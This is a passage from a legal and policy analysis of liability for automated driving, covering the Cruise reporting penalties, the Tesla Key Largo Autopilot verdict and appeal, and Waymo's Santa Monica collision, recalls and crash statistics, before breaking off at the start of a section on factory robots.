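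Prosecutors criminally charged the company over its report, not over the pedestrian's injuries. In Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver over the death. False reporting was easier to prove because the regulator had specified in writing what the report had to contain. A criminal case over the pullover would have had to show that a design choice was much worse than ordinary carelessness. Penalties for incomplete reports are also useful in themselves, because the company that runs a driverless car usually holds the best evidence of what the car did.

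Fortune reported in May 2024 that Cruise had agreed to pay the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement, several times the $2.1 million in fines. Because of the settlement, no court decided how to divide the damages between Cruise and the Nissan's driver.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service because of the accident and the suspension, which must have made both problems worse, but GM might have given up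 on robotaxis anyway.

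## Tesla's Autopilot and the Key Largo crash, 2019 to 2026

Unlike Uber and Cruise, which ran their own cars, Tesla sells its cars to the public. Owners decide where to use Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and must watch the road while using it.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when the car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and severely injuring him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the fault to the company.

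Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence shortly before the trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The two sides agreed on most facts about the crash and disagreed mainly about its cause.

### The last 66 seconds

McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Because the road was not a highway, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. For the next 66 seconds, or roughly a mile, the car kept steering itself. It gave no further alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut down and displayed a visual warning.

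McGee had dropped his phone and was reaching for it on the floor when the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, went straight on where the road ended, and hit the side of the Tahoe. He told police, "I dropped my phone and looked down and I ran the stop sign."

An attentive driver would have stopped easily. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds at 62 mph. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in about 96 metres. His speed also made the collision worse, since the car had nearly twice the kinetic energy it would have had at 45 mph.

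The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph, but neither activated. The owner's manual gives the warning system's range as up to 525 feet (160 metres). A warning at that distance would have given McGee up to 3.8 seconds to look up and start braking. The actual time would probably have been shorter, because a black car parked side-on at night is hard to recognise from so far away.

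### What the accelerator did to Autopilot

In 2019, Autopilot combined traffic-aware cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver still had to deal with stop signs, traffic lights and anything else the system missed, and McGee testified that he knew this.

Pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control until the driver lets go, as in an ordinary car, but Autosteer continues. Both sides agreed that Autopilot had remained on to some degree but disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking.

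This combination of settings was dangerous because the car steered well enough for McGee to look away from the road for longer than he could have in an ordinary car, but the cruise control would no longer brake for anything in front of him. Tesla could have made Autosteer end after several seconds of continuous acceleration, although a sudden loss of steering might surprise a driver who relied on it. An audible warning would have been a simpler change, and more useful than a message on a display to a driver whose head was near the floor.

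### Twenty-three strikeouts in three months

Autopilot monitored drivers by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. This is a reasonable test of whether someone is holding the wheel but a poor one of whether they are looking at the road. If the driver did not respond, the car showed messages and sounded chimes. A third warning caused a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

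However, the software treated the drive as over once the driver shifted into Park. After a strikeout, McGee would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and turn Autopilot on again. This took him two and a half minutes on average. In three months of owning the car, he had 23 strikeouts, about one for each 100-mile trip between Boca Raton and the Keys. He had already had one on the day of the crash, and the next chime would have caused another.

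Tesla recorded all of this but did not retrain McGee or significantly restrict his use of the system. A carmaker has less control over its customers than Uber had over its safety drivers, but it can lock customers out of a feature without employing anyone to watch them.

Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that day. Bloom found Tesla's argument persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She reasoned that longer suspensions would have made McGee either more careful or more likely to be locked out. She also noted that Tesla had since introduced a one-week suspension.

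Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was weak, because it came from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But his argument about the day of the crash did not depend on that evidence. If the strikeout earlier in that drive had lasted a week, McGee would have had to steer the rest of the way himself.

### A road outside the operating domain

The owner's manual stated that Autosteer was intended only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. Card Sound Road was neither, but Tesla let drivers turn Autosteer on there.

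After investigating an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. It argued in court that NHTSA had rejected the recommendations and that the driver is responsible for deciding when to use a driver-assistance system.

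Engineers call a restriction by location a geofence. According to Moore, at least two other manufacturers had limited where drivers could use their systems by 2019, and Tesla had the means to do the same. The crash supports his claim about Tesla. The cruise control had capped the speed at 45 mph because the car was not on a highway, so the software already had much of the information a geofence would have needed.

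It is harder to show that a geofence would have saved Benavides Leon. Moore conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But a driver who has to steer cannot safely spend long looking down, and McGee knew the road well. The plaintiffs had to show only that a defect contributed substantially to the crash, not that the crash was impossible without it.

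### Marketing as evidence of a defect

The plaintiffs originally claimed design defect, failure to warn, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. Bloom dismissed the last two claims before trial, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The misrepresentation claim was most directly about Tesla's publicity, but the publicity was still relevant to the two remaining claims. Florida, like California, uses the consumer test for design defects, and advertising helps to form consumers' expectations.

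The plaintiffs could point to public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Parts of the commercial were staged, and one car crashed during filming. In 2016 Musk described autonomous driving as "basically a solved problem" and said that the radar would make the car brake for anything dense, even an alien spaceship. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe by the next year at the latest.

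Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested before the trial that such marketing might make a jury more willing to blame the designers than the driver.

The link between the publicity and McGee was weaker. There was no evidence that he had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, but also that he expected it to stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible, because someone can accept responsibility for driving and still expect the car to correct an occasional mistake.

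Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, blamed the crash on McGee's complacency and his confusion about what Autopilot could do. She had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself. That is a small share, but a lot of people for a product sold in such numbers.

The plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claim depended on which danger they meant. Every driver knows that running a stop sign while looking at the floor is dangerous, but it is much less obvious that a car can keep steering itself after it has stopped braking for obstacles. Tesla had warned about this on the display, and it required drivers to agree to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The sides disputed whether McGee had read the manual. Tesla argued that if he hadn't, a better manual would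 have made no difference. That argument is less convincing for warnings that drivers see or hear while driving.

### Tesla's case that McGee was the only cause

Tesla argued that McGee had caused the crash alone. He was speeding, he had taken over the accelerator, and he admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision and that, in the last five seconds, McGee was better placed to prevent it than Tesla.

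Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 would have avoided the Tahoe. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, ran tests on a track belonging to Exponent, the consultancy that later investigated Cruise's crash. In the first tests, cars approached the rear of a dummy vehicle at 25 mph in daylight. Bloom excluded the results because the conditions were too different from the crash. She allowed later tests, in which cars drove at about 60 mph towards the side of a vehicle at night, although Harrington had switched driver assistance off. The parties disputed whether that setting matched McGee's car.

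Harrington's tests were relevant to whether better emergency braking was feasible. They did not rebut the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have locked McGee out after a strikeout or prevented him from using Autosteer on that road, because neither measure would have required the car to recognise a parked vehicle in the dark.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that in October 2025, two months after the verdict, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations in its handling of evidence. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. As in the Cruise case, the company held the best evidence of what its car had done.

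### Why reports give $329 million and $243 million

The jury set compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, at $129 million. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | McGee's share | Tesla's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $86.43 million | $42.57 million | $129 million |
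| Punitive damages | None | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $86.43 million | $242.57 million | $329 million |

The larger figure is the jury's total award, which Law360 used in its headline on the day of the verdict. The plaintiffs had asked for $345 million. The smaller figure is what Tesla has to pay. Liability for the compensatory damages is several in this case, meaning each party owes only its own share, so any compensation for McGee's share has to come from McGee.

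The same division of fault would have cost Uber far more, because it employed the safety driver and would normally have owed her share too. A company that sells a car and leaves the customer to supervise it avoids most of that cost, even if it could have predicted how the customer would behave. Without the punitive award, Tesla would have paid a third of the victims' losses.

### The ruling of February 2026

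Within a month of the verdict, Tesla asked Bloom to overturn it, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by improperly bringing up Musk (Fortune, 2025). She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). On 9 July, several groups filed briefs supporting the company. Some wanted the court to reject Tesla's liability altogether, while others objected only to the punitive damages.

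### Whether liability discourages safer cars

The broadest attack on the verdict is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which insurance and technology trade groups joined. It argues that the plaintiffs wanted three features that were not customary in 2019: a geofence, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The brief adds that such braking would cause more false stops, which could lead to rear-end collisions.

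The point about false stops is fair, and every braking threshold involves the same trade-off. The point about custom is less persuasive, because an unusual feature can still be feasible, and under the risk test feasibility matters more than whether most competitors had adopted the feature. The brief also says McGee overrode every safety feature in the car, but Autosteer was still working, and the parties disputed whether the emergency braking was.

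The Chamber's best argument is that holding Tesla liable could discourage carmakers from offering driver assistance. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needed a geofence or a camera, but not that every car did, so Tesla might have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. The brief calls the result an "innovation tax" on features that could save lives.

That would be a bad outcome if driver assistance made people safer overall, but the argument assumes that Autopilot only adds protection. Unlike a seat belt, Autosteer takes over part of the driver's job, which gives the driver an opportunity to stop paying attention. It seems reasonable to ask the company that creates this risk to take precautions against it. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in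 September that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products. Both the association and the insurers behind the other brief have a financial interest in the matter, since the association's members earn their living from such cases and the insurers pay for them.

### Whether Tesla should also be punished

Tesla has a stronger case against the punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a much higher standard than proof of a defect. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Tesla complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and was less to blame than McGee.

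The last of these arguments is the weakest, because McGee's 67% is only his share of the fault relative to Tesla's. A company could act outrageously and still be responsible for only a third of an accident. Tesla's compliance and its efforts to reduce misuse are stronger arguments because they are evidence against gross negligence. The plaintiffs could reply that Tesla had a record of McGee's strikeouts and still let him reset the system in two and a half minutes.

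*Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025) also helps Tesla. In that case, a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, finding that the system was state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions unless they expect the state's supreme court to disagree. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because that case concerned what the plaintiff could plead, not what a jury had found after a trial. The Foundation replies that the plaintiff in *Banner* had finished gathering evidence.

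Even if punitive damages are allowed, $200 million may be too much. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would be $387 million if based on the full $129 million, but $127.71 million if based on Tesla's share, which would make the award too large. The Foundation relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court used the compensatory damages left after a deduction for fault. That deduction was for the smoker's own fault, whereas here it is for a third party's, so the plaintiffs have some basis for arguing that the cases differ.

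The Foundation also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation in a case like this. The main possible results are:

| Result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Limit of one to one | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
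| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | None |

The court could also grant a new trial. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial, or failing that, to remove or reduce the punitive damages. Electrek reported that about three weeks before that request, the fundraising committee of Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had accepted $25,000 from a political committee tied to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. The firm has many other clients, and the journalist who first reported the timing said nothing proved a connection. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability, including punitive damages, for systems like Autopilot died in committee in March.

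In September the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still undecided on 9 November, when Curley reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

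### Other Autopilot cases

Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a kerb. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself. In October, a jury in Riverside County cleared the company over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

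These verdicts are consistent with the one in Miami. Hsu was the driver, so a jury that thought she should have been watching the road had good reason to reject her claim. The Riverside jury found no manufacturing defect, but the Miami jury did not decide that question because Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before the Key Largo trial. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's warnings, and their lawyers had records of a driver repeatedly abusing the system.

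Criminal courts have so far focused on the driver. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and a judge sentenced him to probation in 2023. Neither his conviction nor Rafaela Vasquez's guilty plea in the Uber case settled whether the companies' designs had contributed to the crashes.

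Most civil claims end before a jury decides them. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash before it went to trial. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez's Model S had hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 mph (113 km/h), killing him and severely injuring his brother. Data from the car indicated that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes. According to NTV's *Tesla, ölümlü otopilot kazası davasında uzlaşmaya gitti* (2026), the judge had found it plausible that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and had let the family use Musk's claim that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla did not admit liability, and the terms are private.

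Marketing can also create liability without an injury. Tesla buyers are suing over its promises about "self-driving" cars, and the company has asked another appeals court to stop them from suing as a group. It argues that there is no proof they all saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. McGee's case has a similar gap in the evidence, but the gap may matter more here because the buyers are suing over the promises themselves. An injured bystander can win by proving that the car was defective, regardless of what its driver had read.

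### The 2023 recall and the federal position

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and control over the car encouraged them to trust it. The agency also criticised the name because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Tesla disagreed with parts of this analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update with stronger alerts and checks on drivers.

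Cummings thought the updated software would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been under suspension that day. But Tesla still did not limit Autosteer to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, and told Tesla of 20 crashes that had happened after the recall.

Federal regulators have since also investigated Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that, despite its name, also requires driver supervision. By July 2026, NHTSA had moved its investigation of how the system performs in poor visibility to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek. In this stage, the agency gathers technical evidence for a possible recall. Electrek described it as one step from a forced recall, which may be a little strong, since NHTSA can also close an engineering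 analysis without one.

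## Waymo's driverless fleet, 2025 and 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Waymo writes the driving software and runs the taxi service, so it is both developer and deployer.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) sets out the preliminary facts. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was empty when it turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the SUV in front. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

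The car stopped almost at once. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Cruise's robotaxi had not waited for this kind of human check in 2023.

### Whether the car should already have been slower

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the impact speed as under 6 mph (10 km/h). According to the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the robotaxi's lower impact speed came entirely from braking about 0.3 seconds sooner.

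Waymo did not name the model, but it is probably the one that *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano, 2023) describes. That model represents a driver whose eyes are always on the danger. Real people cannot drive like that, so the comparison overstates human performance in one respect. But the model covers only the response to an emergency and starts the simulated driver at the robotaxi's speed and position, so it cannot show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

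Federal regulators at NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was school drop-off time and children were nearby. They are also examining whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits around schools. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car's speed at that point was legal. The preliminary facts do not include its speed in the 15 mph zone.

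A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. For the robotaxi, using Waymo's figures, that amount was

17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that began braking at the same point at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. This assumes the girl appeared when the car was in the same place and relies on an impact speed the NTSB has not confirmed. A slower car might also have missed her by giving her more time to cross. She came from the Waymo's left and its right front corner hit her, so she had almost cleared its path.

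Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review of crash reports, says it is unclear whether the car should have been more cautious. The investigators have not settled the question either. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a Reuters report of 20 November, mentions both federal inquiries but gives no findings from either.

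### The same fault in every car

A human driver who misunderstands a traffic rule endangers the people on that driver's route. When Waymo's software contains a mistake, every car running that version can repeat it. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed at least five recalls, most or all of them covering nearly its whole fleet:

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Fix | Anyone hurt? |
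|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Software update by 17 November 2025, now under federal review | No |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Could drive into floodwater on faster roads | Restrictions in bad weather; full update still in development in May | No |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones | Restrictions on freeway driving, then a software update | No injuries mentioned |
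| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; update in development | No |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could move off against an officer's hand signal | Software update by 6 November | One collision; injuries not stated |

The school-bus fault resembles the misspecified objectives in the robot experiments. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses, which is usually sensible, but not when traffic is supposed to wait for the bus. According to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), a stopped car's software could determine that the car was "impeding" the bus, and the car would then drive on.

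The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six more cases in Atlanta. Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. Detection helps less when a child steps out from behind the bus, since a car in Santa Monica responded quickly and still had a collision.

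The update did not end the violations. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Waymo finished installing it, a car passed an Austin bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute while students boarded, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). The district asked Waymo to limit its service while buses were running. Waymo declined, according to Wilkins' *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (2025). The company said its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

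That refusal was Waymo's decision as a deployer. The taxi service could have kept its cars off certain streets for an hour or two each school day, even if the developers needed months to correct the software. If a car had then hit a child, the family could have used the district's request as evidence that Waymo knew of the danger and had an easy way to reduce it.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall because most reported incidents happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police can cite only recorded violations.

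The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded section of a 40 mph road and then drove in. The water swept it into a creek, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026). Waymo restricted its cars the same day. *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) reports that regulators put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100%. Every copy of a program has the same fault, whereas a faulty batch of brakes might affect only a few per cent of the cars a manufacturer recalls. However, a company that owns all its cars can correct or restrict them within hours.

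Waymo had more trouble fixing how its cars handled freeway closures. The June recall followed 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* (2026). The cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' page, reports another 11 incidents in closed lanes in October and November and puts the number of vehicles recalled at 4,488 in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide.

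The hand-signal recall followed a collision in May. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. It had acted on what its sensors currently showed and disregarded earlier information it still needed. Uber's software had done the same in Tempe, where it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

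### Injuries to test drivers

Waymo still uses safety drivers when it tests its cars, and some of these drivers have been hurt without a collision. The news site TechCrunch obtained data reported by companies to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, that included at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries in Sudden* (2026) attributes 16 of them to Waymo's contractors.

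Most of the test drivers' injuries were sprains, back pain and whiplash from sudden braking or swerving. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, and one driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. In another incident, a moving steering wheel caught a driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

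The cars often braked for debris that wasn't there, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). The clearest accounts of this come from Zoox drivers, so false detections may explain fewer of Waymo's cases. One Waymo car injured its driver by braking hard for children in its path. Engadget notes that the data are incomplete because OSHA requires companies to report only some injuries.

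These injuries add to F, the harm from a false stop in the braking formula. A designer who counts only the delay from a false stop will set the braking threshold too low to protect the person in the car. Braking more gently while the evidence is still weak would help protect both the driver and the pedestrian.

Transdev's drivers can claim workers' compensation from Transdev. They may also be able to sue Waymo over a defect in the car, because Waymo is not their direct employer. Waymo's own employees generally could not bring such a suit.

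### What the crash statistics measure

Waymo publishes its own comparisons with human drivers. The best independent check is the study by Teoh and colleagues, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, supported. The two differ in several ways:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
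| Driverless distance | Over 270 million miles | About 50 million miles |
| Comparison group | Estimated human crash rates in five metropolitan areas | 222 billion miles by human drivers in four urban areas, excluding freeways |
| Crashes counted | Crashes that caused an injury, whoever was at fault | Crashes a reasonable person would report to police |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Serious-injury crashes | 95% fewer | No separate comparison |

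The two analyses find nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, but their underlying crash rates differ. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026. That is 0.7 per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 and 1.49. Much of the difference probably comes from unreported crashes, which Waymo's researchers estimate and add to the human total. People do not report about a third of injury crashes to police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The two analyses are better evidence together than either is alone because they count crashes so differently, although both depend on Waymo for the mileage.

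Teoh and colleagues based their injury result on 14 Waymo crashes. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimated reduction ranges from 68% to 89%, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. In another seven crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. Even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be about 72% below the human rate.

The results are less certain for particular places and groups. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. The study found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than human drivers', with a range from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo now reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists over a much longer distance.

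Fatal crashes are even rarer. Human drivers in the study were involved in about one every 45 million miles. Waymo's fleet had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet only as safe as the human drivers would also have none over that distance about a third of the time. Waymo (2025) cautioned that its earlier result for serious injuries was based on few events.

Waymo's injury rate also looks better because nearly half of its cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. This is a real benefit if the empty trips replace other driving, but a smaller one if they add traffic. The study ended before Waymo's recent recalls, and crash rates don't include the times its cars passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

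### Why a better average does not decide one case

At the rates in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have 28 injury crashes per 100 million miles and human drivers would have 149. Nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in the other 121 crashes. The people hurt in the 28 can sue, but each has to prove that a defect or carelessness caused their crash.

Many of the people hurt in these crashes would have a weak claim against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes they counted. In those 10, a court applying the risk test for a design defect would compare the car with a safer version that Waymo could feasibly have built, not with the average human driver. A child hit beside a school bus would have a strong claim if the car could easily have been programmed to wait until the bus's lights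 went off, even if the same software had prevented many crashes elsewhere.

The average human driver is also a low standard in some respects, because human crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate does not make a fleet "safe".

The statistics can still help Waymo in court. If a claimant says the cars should brake sooner, the company could use fleet data to argue that this would cause more false stops and injure more people than it saved. A good record is also evidence against the gross negligence that Florida requires for punitive damages. It should matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether the fleet may operate, because that decision affects everyone on the road.

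### Who counts as the driver

States define the driver of a driverless car differently. Florida treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged. A rule Texas adopted in 2017 makes the system's owner the operator under traffic law. California's vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if there is none, whoever causes the system to engage. In practice, all three definitions point to Waymo as the responsible party for its robotaxis, because it owns the system and puts it into service, and the software that Florida treats as the operator cannot pay a fine.

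These definitions mainly determine who is responsible for a traffic violation. Austin's school police, for example, had cited Waymo's cars 20 times by early December 2025. If someone is injured, a violation is also useful evidence of negligence.

Police in California had no driver to ticket when an empty car broke a traffic rule, so in July 2026 the state introduced notices for these violations, including passing a stopped school bus. The same law requires a two-way voice link to remote operators and an emergency hotline, according to the National Law Review. Companies must also be able to move their cars out of an area within two minutes of a police request. The notices matter mainly for permits, and the state's freeway ban on Waymo shows how much losing permission to drive somewhere can hurt a company.

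No federal law settles who is liable. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit a "safety case" (documented evidence that their vehicles are safe), but it would not create liability rules or shield compliant companies from lawsuits. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February. It was still pending in June, after the full committee had passed other vehicle legislation without major provisions on automated cars, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

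A separate bill on driverless trucks, which another House committee approved 62 to 2 in May, would give the manufacturer the duties of a human driver. This seems similar to Britain's approach, which makes a named company answerable for how a self-driving car drives. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* points out that the American bill leaves product liability and comparative fault as they are, so a jury would still decide who pays after a crash.

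## Factory robots and humanoids

Most people hurt by factory robots work for the company that runs the robots. In the United States, they usually cannot sue their employer for these injuries, so their lawyers bring claims against the firms that built and installed the machine.

### Robert Williams, 1979

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a robotic system built by a division of Litton stored parts on tall racks. In January 1979 the system malfunctioned, and he climbed to its third level. A one-ton transfer vehicle hit him from behind and killed him. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that half an hour passed before anyone found him.

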